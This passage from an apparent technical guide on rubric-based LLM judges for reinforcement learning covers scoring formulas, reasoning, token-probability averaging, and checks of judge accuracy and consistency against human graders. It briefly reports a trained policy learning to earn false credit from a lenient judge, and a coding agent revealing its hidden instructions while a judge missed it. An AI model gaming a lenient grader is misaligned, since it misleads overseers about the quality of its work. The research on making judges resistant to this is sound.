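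Accuracy can stay similar even when many verdicts change. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the combinations when it saw the whole rubric. When the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a sample, 14% of Luna's verdicts changed. So the arrangement does affect Luna's verdicts, but it corrects about as many as it makes wrong.

A failed request also loses more verdicts if it contains the whole rubric. DeepSeek's five failed whole-rubric requests lost 24 verdicts, while nine failed single-criterion requests lost nine. The software recorded three of those nine as "not met". In training, recording failures this way would penalise the policy for the judge's malfunction, so it seems safer to retry the request or leave the answer out of the update.

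One call seems the better default for a short rubric. But none of these rubrics had more than ten criteria, so the results may not hold for the rubrics of 20 or 40 criteria that some developers use.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current models can "think", which means writing out their reasoning at length before they reply. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much this helps a judge. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and compared each model with thinking on and off. The judges chose the better of two answers on RewardBench and saw each pair in both orders. With thinking off, the researchers also tried other forms of help that needed less compute: graded examples in the prompt, a rubric, a reference answer from Sonnet 3.5, and several replies combined into one verdict.

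The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent on three of the four categories, its average over all four, and the computation relative to the plain prompt.

| Set-up | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several replies combined | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven graded examples | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
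| Rubric | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised the average by 10.5 points and less than doubled the computation. Adding seven graded examples raised it by 4.5 points and took eight times the computation, because the judge had to process all seven again for every pair.

The main exception was safety, where a rubric helped more than thinking. The difference was even larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. The safety rubrics described what a correct refusal contains and also penalised refusals of harmless requests. A judge that hasn't been given a developer's policy can't work it out by thinking longer. The comparison treats a rubric and thinking as alternatives, but developers can use both.

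Even with thinking on, the smallest model scored 46.6% on hard chat and 48.1% on safety, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers swapped the answers' order, padded the worse answer, or added misleading remarks, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with thinking on and 85% with it off. Thinking also raised its score on a multilingual version of the benchmark from 75.6 to 84.5.

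Jayarao and colleagues measured computation, but developers usually pay by the word, and providers charge more for words a model writes than for words it reads. In Rao and Callison-Burch's single-criterion runs, the text Luna wrote made up 7% of the text processed but 56% of the cost. Thinking is therefore likely to raise the cost by more than the 1.8 in the table suggests.

Beyond a certain amount, more reasoning seems to add little to a judge's accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch set their judges' reasoning effort to high, each judge's overall accuracy differed by at most 0.5 points from its accuracy at the default setting. High effort cost between 25% and 108% more than medium effort. They did not run any judge without reasoning, so their result applies only to the value of extra reasoning.

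### Criteria that a program can check

Some criteria don't need a judge. A script can count the words in a lease summary at almost no cost and get the same result every time. *Autorubric* tested Gemini 3 Flash on classifying the length of chatbot replies. The model recognised 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model wrote both the replies and the labels, and whether a reply is too long is partly a matter of taste, so the test doesn't measure counting directly. It still suggests that a judge is a poor choice for enforcing a word limit.

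The script's verdict counts toward the score in the same way as the judge's. Searching for a fact is riskier than counting words, because a script that searches for "£950" would also pass a summary that wrongly gives £950 as the deposit.

### From verdicts to a score

Gunjal and colleagues give the basic formula for a weighted rubric. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, let $c_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_j$ be the criterion's weight. With $k$ criteria, the score is the weighted share that the answer meets:

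$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing the summed weights of the satisfied criteria by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria has the same maximum reward as one with five. One scheme uses weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Its pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so the formula needs no negative weights.

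Mahmoud and colleagues use a version that allows negative weights. Avoiding a fault earns as many points as the size of its penalty, and the denominator adds up all the weights without their signs:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j\, c_j \;+\; \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-c_j)}{\sum_{j} |w_j|}$$

The weights in the lease rubric add up to 20 without their signs. Suppose the policy writes four summaries:

| Summary | Rent | Notice | Repairs | No false claim | Under 150 words | Score |
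|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

D comes first even though it exceeds the tenant's word limit, because explaining repairs is worth 3 points and brevity only 2. B scores slightly higher than C. B covers all three topics but invents an obligation, while C is short and accurate but omits the notice period and repairs.

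*Autorubric* handles penalties differently. It adds up the weights of the criteria that are met, with their signs, and divides this sum $S$ by the positive weight alone. It then raises anything below 0 to 0 and lowers anything above 1 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{S}{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j}\right)\right)$$

The positive weights in the lease rubric add up to 15, so A scores 12/15 = 0.80, B 8/15 = 0.53, C 7/15 = 0.47 and D 13/15 = 0.87. The ranking is the same because Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, $(S+5)/20$, and *Autorubric*'s, $S/15$, both increase with $S$.

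However, cutting off scores at 0 can hide improvements. For an overlong summary that invents an obligation and says nothing useful, the sum is −5. If the policy adds a correct account of repairs, the sum rises to −2, but *Autorubric*'s score stays at 0. Mahmoud and colleagues' score rises from 0 to 0.15, so the policy gets some credit for the addition.

If no score reaches a cut-off, the choice between these formulas may not affect training at all. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues use subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For the four lease summaries, D gets about 1.18 and A about 0.78 under either formula. The choice matters more when a developer averages scores over many prompts to compare two models.

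Developers also have to decide how to score an uncertain verdict. *Autorubric* lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the developer can skip that criterion, count it as failed or give partial credit. Suppose the judge has the summary but not the lease, so it can't check for false claims. If the developer skips that criterion, B and D both score 13/15, and a summary loses no points for inventing an obligation.

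### Leaving the total to the judge

Instead of adding up verdicts, a developer can let the judge decide how much each criterion should count. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, the judge sees the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled by importance, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. A program then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = f\big(x,\, y,\, \{d_1,\dots,d_k\}\big)$$

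where $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the criteria and $f$ is the judge itself.

The judge can then consider how faults combine. It might decide that an invented obligation makes summary B worse than C, whatever else B covers. Gunjal and colleagues trained better policies with this method than with fixed weights. But the developer no longer knows why an answer got its score and can't check how the judge weighed the faults. A 7 could mean that the summary is too long or that it omits the notice period.

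A judge can also give a holistic score without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues compared judges with and without one on about 3,000 medical prompts, each with an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered copy of that answer. Judges of different sizes rated both answers from 1 to 10. With a rubric, every judge more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and the smaller judges improved the most.

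Judges tend to use only part of a rating scale. *Autorubric* cites earlier work in which a judge gave mostly 3s on a scale from 1 to 5 and kept to whole numbers even when asked for decimals. In the paper's own chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label on 87% of replies for a yes-or-no criterion about factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly on 38% to 58% of replies and came within one step on 85% to 93%. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so the difference may come from what that criterion measured rather than its yes-or-no format.

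### Averaging to avoid ties

When several answers get the same score, we can't tell from the score which is best. Ties are a particular problem in GRPO. If all the summaries in a group get a 7, each score equals the group's average, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Separate verdicts also produce ties. The five lease criteria allow 32 combinations of verdicts but only 13 different totals.

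One remedy is to use more of the information the judge produces. Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, number or piece of a word) that could come next. Normally the program keeps only the rating the judge writes and discards the probabilities. Lee and colleagues instead take the probabilities of the ratings from 1 to 10, rescale them so that they add up to 1, and compute the expected score:

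$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \cdot P(i \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the judge assigns a rating of 7 a probability of 0.6 for each of two summaries. For the first summary, it assigns 6 a probability of 0.1 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For the second, these two probabilities are reversed. The written rating is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.2 and 6.8. The probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so two answers rarely have the same expected score. Liu and colleagues use the same calculation on a scale from 0 to 9 to give the policy "a more discriminative reward signal".

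Wang and colleagues compared scoring by the judge's expected rating with scoring by its most likely rating. When judges rated answers from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation first, the most likely rating produced a tie on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using the expected rating raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. Nearly all of this improvement came from the tied pairs. A tie counts as half a correct answer, but the expected rating was right on 72% of GPT-4o's ties. That gain of 22 points on 17% of the pairs accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points, so small differences between expected ratings reflected differences in quality.

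A finer scale did not have the same effect. With ratings from 1 to 99, the most likely rating still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, probably because the judges used the same few numbers repeatedly.

Expected scores work less well if the judge writes an explanation before its rating. Once the judge has written that a summary is good but slightly long, it puts almost all the probability on one rating. A short explanation reduced the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by more than half. When Wang and colleagues used expected scores, judges that rated answers did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When Llama rated answers separately, its accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

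This seems to conflict with Jayarao and colleagues' results, but their judges chose between two answers instead of rating them. Wang and colleagues also found that explanations usually helped with direct choices. The kind of reasoning may matter too. Wang and colleagues asked older models for a brief explanation, whereas Liu and colleagues used Qwen3 models that can reason at length. When scoring single answers, most of the Qwen3 models agreed more closely with a stronger judge if they reasoned first. The exception was the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which often skipped its reasoning.

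The same averaging works for individual criteria. If the judge gives a probability of 0.7 that the summary states the notice period, the summary can earn 3.5 of the 5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models" that return these probabilities directly, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both read the whole rubric in one request and write no text, so a developer can't see why they reached a verdict. The three ordinary judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate than them in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The Decider is a trained judge, a Qwen model fine-tuned on about 626,000 examples.

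Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. A developer can then ask the judge for $n$ ratings $s_1$ to $s_n$ of the same answer and take their mean:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_n}{n}$$

Averaging $n$ sampled ratings approximates the expected score, more closely as $n$ grows. It also reduces ties because the mean can fall between two ratings. Five ratings from 1 to 10 can produce 46 different means, while a single rating has only 10 possible values. The judge must reply with some randomness, since five identical ratings are no better than one. If the judge reasons before rating, each rating can follow from a different line of reasoning, which restores some of the spread that is lost when every rating follows from the same explanation.

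The main drawback is that each extra rating requires another call, and the benefit can be small. Combining several replies raised the accuracy of Jayarao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge by less than one point and tripled the computation. In *Autorubric*'s chatbot test, repeated judging raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points, although each set-up ran only once. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors the judge makes every time. A judge that always overlooks the invented obligation in summary B will miss it in all five ratings.

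## Checking the judge's accuracy against people

The most direct way to find errors that a judge makes every time is to have people grade some of the same answers.

### How to run the check

The answers used in this check should come from the policy the developer is about to train, because some models' answers are harder to grade than others'. For *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 models against 30 criteria per case. The groups agreed much more closely on DeepSeek V3.2's answers than on Kimi K2.5's. The answers they disagreed on often sounded plausible but left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit. Developers should repeat the check during training, since the policy's answers change.

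People who know the subject then mark each criterion as met or not met without seeing the judge's verdicts. At least two people should grade each answer independently, because with only one grader, a disagreement with the judge doesn't show which of them was wrong. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried out several annotation teams and kept the most accurate. A hired team and an internal group then labelled everything separately, and the researchers rechecked the evidence wherever the two differed. The work took about 500 hours for 2,458 labels, or about 12 minutes each.

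Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a developer checking a rubric before training should either rewrite such criteria or keep them in the check, because the judge will have to grade them during training.

Finally, the developer compares the two sets of verdicts and counts false credit separately from criteria that the judge wrongly marks as not met. Each type of criterion should also have its own counts, because a judge with an overall accuracy of 90% might find the rent in every lease summary and still miss most invented obligations.

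Small samples give only rough error rates. Suppose people grade 50 lease summaries on five criteria each, and 50 of their 250 verdicts are "not met". If the judge marks 10 of those 50 as met, its estimated false-credit rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%. With 500 "not met" verdicts and the same estimated rate, the interval would run from about 16% to 24%. The judge's verdicts on the same summary tend to be right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

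### Measures of agreement

Suppose people have marked 100 criteria, 80 as met and 20 as not met. Judge A marks all 100 as met. Judge B marks 16 of the 20 unmet criteria as not met, but also 18 of the 80 met ones.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 79% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people agree. Judge A has the highest raw agreement, even though it never finds a fault and would give every lease summary the same score. This problem is common in practice. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of investment-banking tasks in which 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would be 66.3% accurate.

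Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. Judge A gets 100% on met criteria and 0% on unmet ones, while Judge B gets 77.5% and 80%.

F1 measures how well the judge identifies one kind of verdict. For "not met", precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are correct, and recall is the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. F1 combines them:

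$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "not met", Judge B has a precision of 16/34 and a recall of 16/20, which gives an F1 of 0.59. Its F1 for "met" is 0.85. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.72. Judge A's F1 is 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

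$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Judge B marks 66 criteria as met and people mark 80, so they would agree on 0.80 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.34 = 59.6% of criteria by chance. Judge B's kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.596)/(1 − 0.596) = 0.46. In a test of research reports in *Autorubric*, two judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two graders, missing verdicts and ordered scales such as 1 to 5.

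Kappa and macro-F1 both depend on the share of criteria that are met, which makes them hard to compare across studies. For example, if a judge is right on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones, its kappa is 0.80 and its macro-F1 0.90 when half the criteria are met, but 0.43 and 0.71 when 95% are met. Balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases, but it doesn't show that about two-thirds of the judge's "not met" verdicts are wrong in the second. The safest course is to publish the full counts of the judge's verdicts against the human ones.

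Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of whole answers that the judge ranks in the same order as people do. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of machine writing, tested a judge on pairs of texts that 36 expert annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Without a rubric, the judge's preferences matched the experts' on 72% to 78% of pairs, depending on the writing task.

Pairwise accuracy is useful for training because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. However, pairs from a strong and a weak model are easier to rank than two similar answers from one policy. The measure also doesn't detect uniform leniency, since a judge that scored every summary 0.2 too high would still rank every pair correctly.

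### Tests against physicians

The best-known test comes from HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. Physicians marked whether model answers met 34 "consensus" criteria used across many medical conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. They marked 77% as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, scored 0.709. The result doesn't directly cover the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

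The judge agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, repeated the test on 3,000 of these examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 and the physicians scored 0.681. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, on the full set. Gemma scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672.

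These results do not show that the judges grade better than physicians, because a judge can score higher than physicians on this measure just by being less erratic than any one of them. Suppose each physician departs from the majority view on 10% of verdicts, independently of the others. Two physicians then agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them 90% of the time.

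Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in strictness. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and got a HealthBench score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI published using GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the benchmark's hard subset, the difference was 11.6 points. The paper attributes both differences to the judge and no longer compares its scores with published ones.

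In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 was a stricter judge than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of 82,500 criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Its macro-F1 against the physicians averaged 0.759, lower than the 0.777 of Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 physician verdicts raised its score to 0.826.

*Autorubric*'s results on college chemistry exams also favour training on human verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts with no examples and 80.7% with five. An older, much smaller language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on graded exams reached 86.8%.

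### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Disagreement among experts limits how often a judge can match their verdicts. Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench items, and nearly all items had exactly two graders. Any verdict on a split item contradicts one of them, so even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of the individual verdicts.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and neither medical specialty nor the benchmark's own labels accounted for much of it. Some of it may come from physicians grading inconsistently, which can't be measured because no physician graded the same item twice.

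Missing information was one cause of disagreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. A developer can therefore raise agreement a little by giving graders more context, though these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

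It also helps to measure the judge's accuracy separately on items where the experts agree. A verdict that differs from theirs on these items is probably a mistake, whereas a verdict marked wrong on a split item may simply match the other expert's. If experts regularly split on one criterion, the developer should consider rewriting it before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

### Tests on agents' work

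AI agents produce code, spreadsheets and long records of their actions, which are harder to check than a short answer. In April 2025 OpenAI published *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which included an early test of a judge on such work. Agents had to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. The original papers' authors helped write the rubrics, which contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements for 20 papers. Grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, so the researchers built a judge and compared its grades with human grades on attempts at five papers.

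The judge graded each requirement separately, using the paper, the rubric and the most relevant files. Running on o3-mini, it reached an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. OpenAI's larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830. GPT-4o-mini cost $8 and reached 0.59, not far above the 0.49 that random verdicts scored.

The o3-mini judge was best at deciding whether results matched the paper's (0.94) and worst at deciding from the source code whether a method was implemented correctly (0.72). The agents earned nearly all their points on code, so the judge was least accurate on the requirements that mostly decided their ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35.4% on code requirements and less than 2% on those about running the code or matching the results. The human-graded attempts also included modified versions of the original authors' code, which may contain different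 mistakes from an agent's.

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues published RuVerBench, a larger test with 1,615 verdicts on research reports and 843 on records of coding agents at work. The reports average about 7,000 tokens and the records about 49,000. The two independent sets of human labels agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers tested 18 judges, which graded one criterion at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over four types of criteria in each domain.

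| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges came close to the human reference in accuracy. The comparison favours the people, because the final labels used as the standard were based on human labels. Qwen3.5-9B was 6.6 points behind the best judge on research reports but almost 18 points behind on coding records. A developer who tested a cheap judge only on reports would overestimate how well it grades coding agents.

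A judge's accuracy can also vary between types of criteria, so an average over them can mislead. GPT-OSS-20B scored 80.0% when judging whether a coding agent had achieved the requested outcome, but 59.2% when judging whether it had used its tools properly. *RubricEval* (2026), which covers ordinary instruction-following, separates easy criteria from hard ones. Strong open models reached about 90% balanced accuracy on the easy criteria, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only about 56% on the hard ones.

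Peng and colleagues found two common kinds of error. In the first, a judge accepts partial evidence. For example, a user asked a coding agent for a secret key, and the agent refused but revealed its hidden instructions in doing so. The criterion required the agent to keep those instructions hidden, yet the judge marked it as met because the agent had protected the key. In the second, a judge adds requirements that the rubric doesn't contain, such as particular wording.

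GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records and too lenient on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 tended to do the reverse. On average, the mistakes of the three strongest judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, so two judges with the same accuracy may reward quite different behaviour.

Changes to the grading prompt had opposite effects on different judges. Telling the judge to require that criteria be met explicitly and completely raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Grading four or five coding criteria in one call lowered every tested judge's score, often by more than 10 points, but made little difference on research reports. So Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that a judge can grade a whole rubric at once with little loss may not hold for very long material.

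In Dücker and colleagues' banking test, from November 2026, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on what it could inspect. Two investment bankers marked 2,464 criteria on spreadsheets, presentations and other files from 24 tasks, and agreed on 92.1% of them (kappa 0.82). The researchers' judge, which could open the files and run its own checks, was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that involved matching a figure to its source, 15.4% of those that involved tracing a value across files, and 16.1% of those about visual presentation.

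A competing system, which converts the files to text before grading, did almost as well as the researchers' judge on the banking tasks, with 10.3% of verdicts wrong compared with 9.2%. On a second set of tasks, which involved sending messages and managing calendars, the competing system's error rate rose to 21.8%, while the judge's fell to 5.3%. Newer models weren't always better. In the researchers' system, GPT-5.4-Mini identified unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.883, compared with 0.849 for the later GPT-6.1-Sol.

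### Using stronger models as the reference

Human grading is slow, so developers often compare a cheap judge with more capable ones instead. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in May 2026 to choose judges for their training experiments. They took their policy Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts and compared each candidate judge's verdicts on them with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All figures are percentages.

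| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, medical | False credit, science | Wrongly "not met", medical | Wrongly "not met", science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
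| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The error rates are shares of all verdicts, so each domain's three figures add up to 100. This means the error rates understate how often a judge accepts an unmet criterion. For example, if the panel rejected half of the medical criteria, Qwen3-30B-A3B's 37.1% would mean it gave false credit on about 74% of the rejected criteria. It almost never rejected a criterion that the panel accepted, which is consistent with marking nearly everything as met.

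The direction of the judge's errors matters because a policy can learn to earn false credit. Mahmoud and colleagues later saw this happen when they trained a policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On science prompts, more than four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false credit.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people, because models can share mistakes. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote grading guidelines to make them clearer without seeing human labels. Five judges then agreed more with each other but no more with the human graders.

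Mahmoud and colleagues therefore checked their panel against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel's three members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on medicine and 80.1 on science, slightly above GPT-5.4, a panel member. When all three members had to reject a criterion for it to count as not met, the panel scored 80.5 on medicine and 80.3 on science. By this test, the panel was only slightly more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, the better of the two judges that the researchers later used in training.

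GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, only 4 to 6 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B. The check shows that the panel can apply a rubric about as well as other strong judges. It does not measure how accurately any judge grades answers from the much weaker policy the researchers trained, because the experts had graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with different prompts and rubrics.

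## Checking whether the judge is consistent

A judge is consistent if it gives an answer the same score each time it grades it, even if that score is wrong. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures only consistency, so a judge that is wrong on every item in the same way gets a perfect score. But inconsistency limits accuracy, because if a judge marks a criterion as met on one run and not met on the next, one of the verdicts must be wrong.

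### Noise and bias

Averaging several ratings reduces random noise but not bias. Noise is the variation between runs when the same judge grades the same answer with the same prompt. Bias is an error that stays the same across those runs, such as harshness toward every answer or too high an opinion of a particular one. If a developer averages $n$ ratings, then

$$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2_{\text{bias}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n}$$

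In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges each grade 977 Portuguese essays three times, using the 0-to-1,000 scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The noise between a judge's repeated grades had a variance of 1,877. Differences in the judges' overall severity had a variance of 4,048, and their differing views of particular essays and essay topics added 3,716. Averaging one judge's repeated grades reduces the noise but not the other two amounts, which total 7,764.

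| Ratings averaged | Noise variance | Bias variance | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,877 | 7,764 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 626 | 7,764 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 375 | 7,764 | 90.2 |
| 10 | 188 | 7,764 | 89.2 |
| 25 | 75 | 7,764 | 88.5 |

Five ratings remove 80% of the noise variance but lower the typical error by only 8 points. The true errors are probably larger, because these figures measure how far one judge is from the average judge and leave out mistakes that all the judges share.

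Averaging helps somewhat more in GRPO, where a judge's overall severity cancels out because only the differences between answers to the same prompt count. The remaining variance comes from how the judge rates particular essays, which contributes 3,471, and from noise. Averaging five ratings lowers the total variance by 28%, from 5,348 to 3,846.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out where the inconsistency comes from, a developer can regrade one set of answers several times and change one thing each time.

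| Change | What to compare |
|---|---|
| None: send the same prompt again | The verdicts from each run |
| Reword the instructions | The verdicts, allowing for disagreement between identical runs |
| Reorder the criteria | Each criterion's average score in each position |
| Use a different score scale | The ranking of the answers |
| Swap the two answers in a pair | Which answer wins |
| Use another judge model | The average score and the ranking |
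| Use an updated version of the judge | The average score on a fixed set of answers |

Answers that people have already graded are the most useful for this, because they also show which version of the set-up is more accurate.

### Running the same prompt again

Variation between identical runs depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran five judges five times on 100 samples each. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of verdicts. Agreement was 0.89 with the temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7.

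In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges, three times each, with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. All three were less reliable when they compared two chatbots' conversations. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of 761 comparisons.

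Turning off the randomness makes a judge give the same answer each time, but it didn't make these judges more accurate. With the randomness off, their accuracy on the summaries was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than the average for single runs with it on, which is about as much as those runs differed from each other. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Noise in the judge's grades can also change the order of models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

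### Rewording the instructions

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdicts even when the judge is nearly deterministic. Subasic and colleagues had a model write four new versions of each grading prompt, which human annotators rated as highly equivalent. With the temperature near zero, the judges' agreement across the five wordings (kappa) averaged 0.40 according to the paper's main table, but 0.24 according to its text. Ten people who graded with the same wordings reached 0.80. The judges were most consistent when they checked whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69), and least consistent when they gave a yes-or-no verdict on the quality of a dialogue response (0.26) or rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10 (0.28).

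When a judge ranked four models by the correctness of their answers, 43% of rank positions differed between wordings. But on one set of dialogues, the ranking stayed the same under every wording.

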